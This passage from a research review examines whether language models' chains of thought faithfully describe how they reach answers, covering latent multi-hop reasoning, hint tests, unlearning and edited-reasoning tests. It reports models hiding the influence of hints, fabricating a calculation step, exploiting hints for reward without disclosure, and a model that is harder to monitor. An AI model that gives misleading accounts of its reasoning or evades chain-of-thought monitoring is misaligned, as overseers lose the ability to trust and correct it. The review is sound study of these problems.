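Bhan and colleagues did alter the hidden states in a separate task, which was to sort news articles and legal clauses into categories. They computed a vector for each concept, such as "financial markets", by subtracting the average hidden state of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. They then removed increasing amounts of the vector from the hidden states and measured how the probability of the model's chosen category changed. They scored each explanation by the percentage of the concepts it mentioned that influenced the choice. On news articles that the models had sorted correctly, the average score was 54.6 percent for the smallest Gemma model,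 96.0 for the middle one and 74.0 for the largest, so bigger models' explanations were not consistently more faithful.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* also alters hidden states, but compares those that matter to the answer with those that matter to the explanation. Models with extra training to behave as people want tended to give more faithful explanations by this test.

### How many hops current models manage

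The Gemma 2 models date from 2024, and newer models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The questions combine facts that rarely occur together, and always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5 percent of the time.

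| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to write the start of the model's reply and count any response that included reasoning as wrong.

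Greenblatt measured the scores of Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 percent on two-hop questions and 18 percent on three-hop questions. The numbers contain nothing about Tesla or the elements, but they give the network more positions to compute at. Text before an answer can therefore improve the answer without describing any of the reasoning behind it.

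OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further later in 2026. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts. One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a certain city's airport is named. Subramani made the chain longer by describing the city less and less directly:

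| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Accuracy falls as the chain grows, which one would expect if Astra were working through the steps rather than recalling a memorised answer. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal and used hand-picked questions, so the percentages aren't comparable with Greenblatt's.

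A broader measure is how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time without written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff (2026) estimated this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, using 43 sets of tasks that included mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. They expected it to reach about seven minutes by 2028 if the trend continued. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates that Astra's time is probably already 15 to 40 minutes, though this is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks.

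### Why Astra can do more

The Fortune article *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that Astra passes its hidden states through some of the same layers more than once. This resembles back-patching, except that the repetition is part of the model's design. A network that identifies the bridge entity late can use the layers that contain the next fact on a later pass. Subramani considers this a likely reason for Astra's results.

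Others doubt that looping has changed much. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, argues that a stronger model writes shorter chains of thought simply because it makes fewer mistakes and so needs fewer corrections.

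That may explain the shorter chains, but not how a model can look up four or five facts in sequence without writing any of them down. Subramani points out that some mechanism inside the network must make the extra lookups possible, but researchers outside OpenAI can't decode or alter Astra's hidden states to find it.

### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Even a model that writes a chain of thought may settle on its answer partway through. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Boppana and colleagues (2026), which found that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. The text after that point is close to a post-hoc explanation, although it comes before the stated answer.

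Du and colleagues measured how much each step of a chain of thought matters. They cut the chain off at a given point, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. With V as that proportion, the importance of a step is:

importance = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

In one solution to a geometry problem, two steps began with "Alternatively" and suggested looking for a mistake, so a reader could not have told from the wording which one mattered. The first had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the second led the model to find a sign error in the position of a point and raised that probability from about 52 to 94 percent.

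The researchers also measured the share of responses in which the correct answer was more likely than not from the first step of the chain to the last. For the smallest Qwen3 model, this share was 24 percent in ordinary mode and 61 percent in reasoning mode. In ordinary mode, it rose with model size, from 25 to 39 percent. Du and colleagues conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

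A high value at the start means that the model will reliably reach the answer. It doesn't show that the model has already found it, because each of the 50 continuations includes new written reasoning. A person who is good at long division will almost certainly get the right result, but still has to do the division. To find out whether the model already has the answer, researchers would have to make it answer immediately or decode the answer from its hidden states.

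Many of the Qwen3 models' responses to easy school mathematics problems contained no step that noticeably changed the outcome, while nearly all their responses to hard competition problems contained at least one.

### What this means for explanations

As models get better at latent reasoning, their two-step explanations may more often match how they reached their answers. Bhan and colleagues found that the share of right answers with a correct bridge entity in both the explanation and the hidden states rose from 40 percent in the smallest Gemma model to 62 percent in the largest.

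Viteri and colleagues argue that hard problems force a model to use its written steps. But this argument applies to fewer problems each year, so written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

Models that can reason silently don't always do so, and Ward and colleagues point out that some write out reasoning they don't need. But the written reasoning can become less informative about what the model is doing. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

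## Tests that change the question and watch the explanation

Researchers can change a question and see whether the answer changes, even when a company keeps its model private and they can't decode its hidden states. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes this as the common way to test faithfulness, because a model's actual reasoning is usually unknown. If a change to the question alters the answer, a faithful explanation should mention what made the difference.

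Suppose the Barracuda question lists four companies as possible answers, and a model picks Portrait Records. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Capitol Records. If the model now picks Capitol and explains only that Capitol released Little Queen, its explanation omits the reason its answer changed.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

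1. Each model answered every question without a hint.
2. It answered again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. With five kinds of written hint, this made 29,880 trials (498 × 12 × 5).
3. Young kept the 10,276 trials in which the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role in 7,161 of these.

disclosure rate = 7,161 / 10,276 = 69.7%

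The test leaves out trials in which the answer stayed the same, because an explanation need not mention a hint that the model ignored. A few of the 10,276 answers probably changed by chance, since a model may answer the same question differently when asked twice. The test would wrongly count the explanations for those answers as omitting a cause.

### Biasing cues

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in 2023. They hid one cue in the prompt by reordering the answer options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options and argued in detail for the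 wrong answers.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. A model that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

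Young used the same six kinds of hint, with different wording. The results for the five written ones were:

| Kind of hint | What the prompt claims | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
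| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | This answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison. The models disclosed social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules.

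Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the two studies. A disclosure rate therefore depends heavily on the details of the test.

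The rate also depends on how explanations are judged. Young's other scoring method accepted any explanation that contained certain keywords and used a panel of models to judge the rest, which gave Qwen3.5-27B a rate of 98.9 percent. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, Qwen's rate was 68.3 percent.

Users who see only the final reply learn much less. Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may leave it out when they summarize a long chain of thought.

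### Inserted words

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained T5 models to answer and explain questions from e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE (in ComVE, the task is to pick the sentence that defies common sense). They changed the models' answers by inserting ordinary words that don't suggest an answer.

In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the hypothesis became "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction". The natural reason for this answer is that the suit in the premise is black, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person."

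To find words that changed answers, the researchers trained another model to suggest insertions, and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it mentioned none of the inserted words. The highest totals for each collection were:

| Collection | Questions with a changed answer | Of these, explanation omitted the inserted words | Share of all questions |
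|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |
| CoS-E | 67.5% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| ComVE | 61.8% | 84.0% | 51.9% |

Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these totals as overall rates of unfaithfulness. They searched for failures, and a longer search might have found more. An inserted word could also make the model attend more to another part of the sentence, and an explanation that cited that part would then be partly right. They expect this to be rare but did not test it.

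They also compared explanations written for a particular label with explanations written without one. Neither kind was consistently more faithful, which gives little support to the idea that explaining before answering makes explanations more faithful.

Their other test turns the explanation into a new question. One model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The researchers then gave it "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, and it answered "entailment", contradicting its explanation. On ComVE, between 22.7 and 40.3 percent of explanations failed a similar test, depending on the model.

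### Comparing stated and actual influences

Researchers can add hints or words to a question and test whether the explanation mentions them. An explanation can also misrepresent the influence of information already in the question. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

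The researchers call a piece of information such as the candidates' genders a concept. They change or remove one concept at a time and compare the model's answers before and after. If p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and p′(y) its probability after the change, then:

effect of a change = Σ p′(y) × ln( p′(y) / p(y) )

The sum covers all possible answers. For the nurse question, the effect of swapping the genders is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. A change that made no difference would have an effect of 0. If the researchers try several changes to a concept, they average the effects.

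The researchers also measure how often the explanations imply that each concept mattered. The explanations never implied that gender did. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and these frequencies. It is close to 1 if the explanations most often cite the concepts that affect the answer most. Since each question contains only a few concepts, the researchers use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

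They applied the method to 30 questions from a medical licensing exam, removing one concept at a time and collecting 50 responses to each version. One question describes a young woman with anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asks how to manage her condition in the long term. These are the results for three of the concepts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cited it |
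|---|---|---|
| Her mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Her vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor who read these explanations would not learn that the patient's mental state had the largest effect on the model's choice.

Across the 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The ranking is uncertain because the sample is small and the plausible ranges overlap widely (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude). GPT-4o also rewrote the questions and judged the explanations, sometimes making mistakes. The method can also fail when concepts are related, because the remaining text may reveal the removed concept.

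The method can also show what kind of influence the explanations omit. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was "generally incompetent". The models almost always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, the GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The question was still ambiguous, so something else had made them cautious. The researchers attribute the caution to safety training, which the explanations didn't mention.

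### Does leaving out a cause make an explanation unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2025, argue that a chain of thought cannot explain an answer adequately without further checks. They propose four conditions for faithfulness:

- Causal relevance: the written steps affect the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated reasoning, which was not just made up to justify it.
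- Completeness: the reasoning includes all the critical causes.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets standards such as logical correctness.

They are inconsistent about soundness. They call all four conditions necessary, but also say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model may itself reason badly.

Their evidence includes explanations that omit hints and models that correct mistakes without saying so. For instance, a model might calculate one side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length, 13, in the next step. They think such mismatches are likely to persist because a network performs many calculations in parallel, while its text can describe only one sequence of steps.

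They also examined 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and estimated that 21.7 percent relied on the text as an account of the model's computation. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the overall figure is approximate.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation that omits a hint can still describe other parts of the reasoning accurately. They call such an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose explanations omitted the hint at least 80 percent of the time when it changed the answer. Their automatic judge found only 31 percent of the mentions, so the true omission rate may be lower.

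Many of these explanations passed other tests, including one that replaces the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changes. In some settings, more than half passed.

Zaman and Srivastava then asked whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They sampled 128 responses per question. If n of these follow the hint and c of the n mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is:

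faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With a professor's hint, one small Gemma model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

This conclusion is too strong, because the score rises with k whenever the model sometimes mentions the hint. If 4 of 32 responses mention it, the score is 0.125 for one response and about 0.95 for 16, but a user who reads one response still has a one-in-eight chance of seeing the hint mentioned. The researchers sampled more responses but didn't ask for longer ones, so the experiment doesn't show that responses omit the hint for lack of space. For hints in metadata or visual marks, the small models' scores barely rose with k, which by the researchers' own reasoning suggests real unfaithfulness.

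Their best evidence comes from separating the hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect it has through the written reasoning. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

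Suppose the probability of the wrong answer, "Capitol Records", is normally 0.05. It rises to 0.25 if the researchers add the professor's hint but keep the original reasoning, so the direct effect is 0.20. If they instead remove the hint but keep the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it, the probability is 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.40. In this invented example, the reasoning itself makes the wrong answer more likely, even if it never mentions the professor.

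Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects for all three small models with the professor's hint. The text therefore did more than justify an answer the model had already fixed. But it would still mislead a reader about why the model argued for Capitol.

Sometimes the stated reasoning is false as well as incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. As Barez and colleagues recount, the model worked backwards from 4, invented an intermediate value of 0.8 and presented it as the result of a calculation. Discovering this required examining the model's internal features, because a reader could not have learned it from noticing that the explanation left out the hint.

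The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues don't require a faithful explanation to describe every internal calculation, but they do require it to include the critical causes, such as a hint that changes the answer. Their more modest conclusion, that a chain of thought should be checked before anyone relies on it as an explanation, is well supported.

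According to both papers, mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the rest of an explanation is faithful. An explanation could attribute the answer to the professor's hint and still include a made-up step about Little Queen. Hint tests can show that an explanation left out the hint, but they can't confirm that the model used the bridge entity.

### Why the cue test is losing its power

The test works well only if models follow cues often enough. If a hint changes a third of the answers to 498 questions, researchers have 166 explanations to check, enough to estimate a disclosure rate of 60 percent to within about 7 points. If it changes only 1 percent of the answers, they have five explanations, and three disclosures out of five would be compatible with a true rate from about 15 to 95 percent. Those few cases may also be unusual, for example because the model was already unsure of the answer.

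Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a safety report published with the models in May 2025, still had a section on "Reasoning faithfulness with clues". Mayne, Kang and colleagues write that models began to ignore the cues reliably with Claude Opus 4, and they call this the "vanishing signal problem".

Anthropic dropped the test for its next major model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* states that the company has no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" because earlier tests, such as those of Chen and colleagues, relied on subtle misbehaviour that recent models no longer regularly show.

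Anthropic reviewed reasoning from late in training and a limited set of test conversations instead of reporting a score. It found no reasoning that was clearly misleading about what the model went on to do, and expected Sonnet 4.5 to be "reasonably faithful". This is weaker evidence than a controlled test would give, since a reviewer can't notice an influence that leaves no trace in the text. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, published soon afterwards, still describes the faithfulness of the model's visible reasoning as uncertain.

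Counting how often models mention a hint, whether or not their answers change, is a different measure from counting mentions only when the answers change. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. The models mentioned the hints in only 20.7 percent of trials. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4 percent of the time. Mehta concludes that the models choose not to report what they have seen. But a model that ignores a hint can leave it out without misrepresenting its reasoning, and asking about hints prompts the model to look for one.

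Telling models to report hints raised the reporting rate to 100 percent, but it also produced apparent reports in 68.2 percent of trials that had no hint and reduced accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. The reporting figures are doubtful because Mehta's automatic check counted any response that contained the word "hint", including a correct statement such as "I see no hints".

Cue tests still work on many models. The claim by Mayne and colleagues that the method "no longer works" is too broad, although it fits the Claude models that Anthropic describes. The 12 models Young tested in 2026 changed their answers to match the hint in about 20 to 45 percent of trials, averaged across hint types. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, which may have made them more persuasive.

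Developers can also train models to pass a well-known test. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers may teach models to mention artificial hints without making their explanations more faithful about anything else. Concept-level tests are harder to pass this way because they use ordinary information in the question and don't depend on a model following a planted cue. Mayne and colleagues also use ordinary variations of a question, but measure how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to them.

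## Tests that change the explanation and watch the answer

If a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, damaging the reasoning should change the answer. Suppose a model writes that Barracuda is on Little Queen and that Portrait Records released Little Queen, then answers "Portrait Records". A researcher changes "Portrait Records" to "Capitol Records" in the reasoning and asks for the answer again. If the model still answers "Portrait Records", it did not depend on that part of the reasoning for the name. Unlike a hint test, this test works even when the model ignores cues.

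Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built four tests on this idea. They used a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model wrote 100 chains of thought averaging four sentences each.

### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing

Early answering cuts the chain off after each sentence and asks for the answer each time. If m(x) is the share of answers that match the original when the model sees a fraction x of its reasoning, the score is the area over the curve:

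score = ∫₀¹ (1 − m(x)) dx

The score is the average share of answers that differ. A score of 0 means the model would have given the same answer wherever the researchers stopped it.

In the mistake test, another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continues from there. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2 percent of the population. After the researchers changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. If it had chosen the nearest option, 7.2 percent, the test would have counted the reasoning as ignored even though the model had followed it. At least 80 percent of the inserted mistakes were plausible, but some of the rest may have given the model little reason to change its answer.

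Paraphrasing checks whether the model hides useful information in its choice of words. A second model, which can't see the question, rewords only the beginning of the chain of thought, because the end usually states the answer. The first model then writes the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording did not seem to matter.

The filler test replaces the whole chain with rows of dots. If dots improved accuracy as much as reasoning does, the benefit would come from the extra computation and not from the content of the text. The dots did not improve accuracy, and on two tasks it fell slightly.

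The other two tests gave very different results from task to task:

| Task | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
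| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Writing out the reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on the three science sets. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. Dependence also varies with the method, and was strongest with the separate contexts that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used.

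### The effect of model size

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on a simpler measure, how often a model's answer with written reasoning differs from its answer without it. Later papers summarise the result in conflicting ways. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, writes that larger models generally showed higher faithfulness, while Du and colleagues cite the Lanham paper for doubts "especially for larger models".

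In the original paper, a middle-sized model scored best on most tasks because reasoning changed its answers most often. This model, with 13 billion parameters, changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion on seven of the eight tasks. On six tasks, it also did so more often than the smaller models, which gained little or no accuracy from writing out their reasoning. On addition problems, reasoning changed the answer less often as models grew and as the problems became easier.

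Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a similar pattern in other models and a flaw in the measure. Some small models nearly always choose the same letter. Their answers stay the same with and without reasoning, so the measure makes them look unfaithful when they are only guessing. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the options:

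u = share of questions with the same answer with and without reasoning

n = share of questions with the same letter before and after shuffling

corrected unfaithfulness = u / n

In an invented example, a small model with u = 0.90 and n = 0.90 scores 1.0. A capable model with u = 0.80 might have n = 0.25, because it still picks the right answer when that answer's letter changes, and would score 3.2. After the correction, the small models no longer looked especially unfaithful, but larger Llama 2 models still scored worse than smaller ones.

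The corrected score closely followed accuracy, with an R² of 0.74. Part of that link probably comes from the formula, since a model that usually answers correctly will have a low n. Bentham and colleagues reject the conclusion that a more accurate model must be less faithful and advise against using this measure for faithfulness.

Size is a poor predictor for more recent models too. In Young's hint tests, it explained only about 7 percent of the variation among 12 models. Mehta applied the with-and-without comparison to newer models on 100 school mathematics problems and found that reasoning changed 27 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's answers. The figure rose to 89 percent with five sampled solutions per problem instead of one. Sampling more solutions shouldn't change the average per solution, so the measurement is probably unreliable.

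### Causing an answer and describing its cause

Lanham and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning can affect the answer without being faithful, and that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. Their tests show whether the written reasoning caused the answer, but not whether it describes how the model reached that answer.

Suppose a model picks Portrait Records because it is the only company named in the passages. The model then writes the two steps about Little Queen and copies the company's name from the second step into its answer. If a researcher changes the name in that step to Capitol, the answer changes too. The explanation caused the answer and passes the mistake test, but it misstates why the model chose the company.

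Suppose another model gets to its answer by way of Little Queen in its hidden states, as Claude 3.5 Haiku got to Austin by way of Texas. It has the answer before it writes the same two steps. Cutting or corrupting those steps doesn't change the answer, so the text fails the tests even though it correctly describes how the model got there.

Filler can improve answers without describing anything, as the numbers that helped Gemini 3 Pro showed. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but warned against assuming the same of larger models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* showed that the warning was right. Filler such as a row of numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45 to 51 percent when the model had to answer immediately.

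*Reading Between the Dots* examined two other models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they computed over such filler. Moving the internal values stored at the filler positions from one question to another swapped the answers. The computation at those positions therefore affected the answer, though a reader would have seen only dots or numbers.

### Removing the knowledge behind a step

Deleting a sentence from the text leaves the model free to recall the same fact from its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove the fact from the weights themselves. This is called unlearning. Their procedure has four steps:

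1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with and without written reasoning. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. They split the reasoning into sentences.
3. For each sentence, they train a fresh copy of the model to make its content words less probable. They change only the layers thought to store facts, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original.
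4. They ask the altered model the question again, without any written reasoning. If the answer changes for at least one sentence, they count the whole chain as faithful.

In the Barracuda example, the altered model would be less likely to produce "Barracuda is on the album Little Queen". If it then named a different company, its original answer probably depended on that fact.

The researchers measured how far the probability of the sentence fell:

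efficacy = (probability before − probability after) / probability before

Average efficacy ranged from 19 to 72 percent, depending on the model and the questions. As a check for wider damage, each altered model answered 20 other questions from the same collection, and at least 95 percent of the answers stayed the same. Scores on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points.

Unlearning usually changed more answers than inserted mistakes did. These are the results on two of the four collections:

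| Model | OpenBookQA, unlearning | OpenBookQA, mistakes | StrategyQA, unlearning | StrategyQA, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.3% | 18.0% | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.6% | 45.9% | 71.0% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 35.7% | 48.2% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 mini | 46.2% | 38.5% | 22.2% | 49.7% |

The models answered the questions behind all these chains the same way with and without reasoning, so none of the chains would count as necessary to the answer under the measure that Lanham and colleagues used to compare model sizes. But the unlearning results suggest that many of them still describe knowledge the model used.

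When the answer changed, the reasoning usually changed too. GPT-4o mini judged that the new reasoning supported a different answer in 67 to 94 percent of the cases where the altered model gave the same new answer with and without reasoning.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the unlearning may have failed, the model may have another way to reach the answer, or the reasoning may be unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds.

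But some changed answers may be misleading too. Unlearning "Little Queen was released by Portrait Records" makes the words "Portrait Records" less probable, so the model might name another company even if it had never used the album to reach its answer. Removing the sentence that links the song to the album would be a better test. Counting a chain as faithful if it has at least one sentence whose removal changes the answer also favours long chains.

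The researchers also asked people to rate how well the steps supported the answer for a sample of 100 questions. These ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the steps. The steps that most affected the model's answer were often not the ones people rated as most supportive.

### Steps that matter and steps that look important

Du and colleagues compared apparent and actual importance on a larger scale, with language models as the readers. They measured a step's importance by having the model continue 50 times from before and after that step. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95 percent confident that it changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Fewer than 2 percent of steps were consequential in mathematics solutions by the smallest Qwen3 model in ordinary mode.

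Four Qwen models, including the one that had written the solutions, then read the solutions and rated every step. Models scored higher for ranking important steps near the top. The maximum score was 1, and random guessing scored about 0.02. Even a perfect model couldn't reach 1, because 50 continuations give only an estimate of each step's importance. The best model scored about a ninth of what the researchers estimated was the highest realistic score.

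Training readers for this task helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where the trained readers scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half the realistic maximum. On solutions with a right answer, they scored only 0.07 to 0.10. Wrong solutions may be easier because the consequential step is often the last one, where the model states a wrong answer. The study did not test people, who might do better than these readers.

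A step can also be accurate and have no measurable effect. Du and colleagues gave the small model, now in reasoning mode, 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. With a cue suggesting the writer was not in the wrong, the model gave that answer 95 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent without the cue. The cue also reduced the share of responses with any consequential step from 58 to 15 percent. In most responses, then, even a sentence that mentioned the cue made no difference, because the model was going to follow the cue anyway.

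A step with an importance of zero may still be necessary. If a strong model can solve a logic problem from any point in its reasoning, no single step changes its chance of success. But the model may still have to write that step at some point, and could fail if it wrote a wrong one instead.

### Why the tests disagree

Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests which edit text measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with each other. A faithful model should pass these tests, but an unfaithful one can too, because different internal processes may produce answers and explanations that happen to agree.

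They ran eight tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples for each combination. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI examples that each test counted as faithful. The inserted-words and hint tests change the question, and the others change the reasoning.

| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B, chat version | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 65 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
| Hints | 1 | 38 | 1 | 100 |
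| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Filler | 57 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Inserted mistakes | 58 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 99 | 100 |

GPT-2 is the clearest example of the problem. It gave the same answers however the researchers changed its reasoning, so it failed every test where the answer should change and passed the paraphrasing test, where it should not. Its accuracy was close to chance, and neither the failures nor the pass shows how well its explanations describe the way it produces answers.

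The tests can disagree without being wrong. Lanham and colleagues designed theirs to detect different failures and regarded none of them as conclusive. But a single percentage from one test can't represent a model's overall faithfulness. The tests also gave noticeably different results when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated them, because the models wrote new explanations each time.

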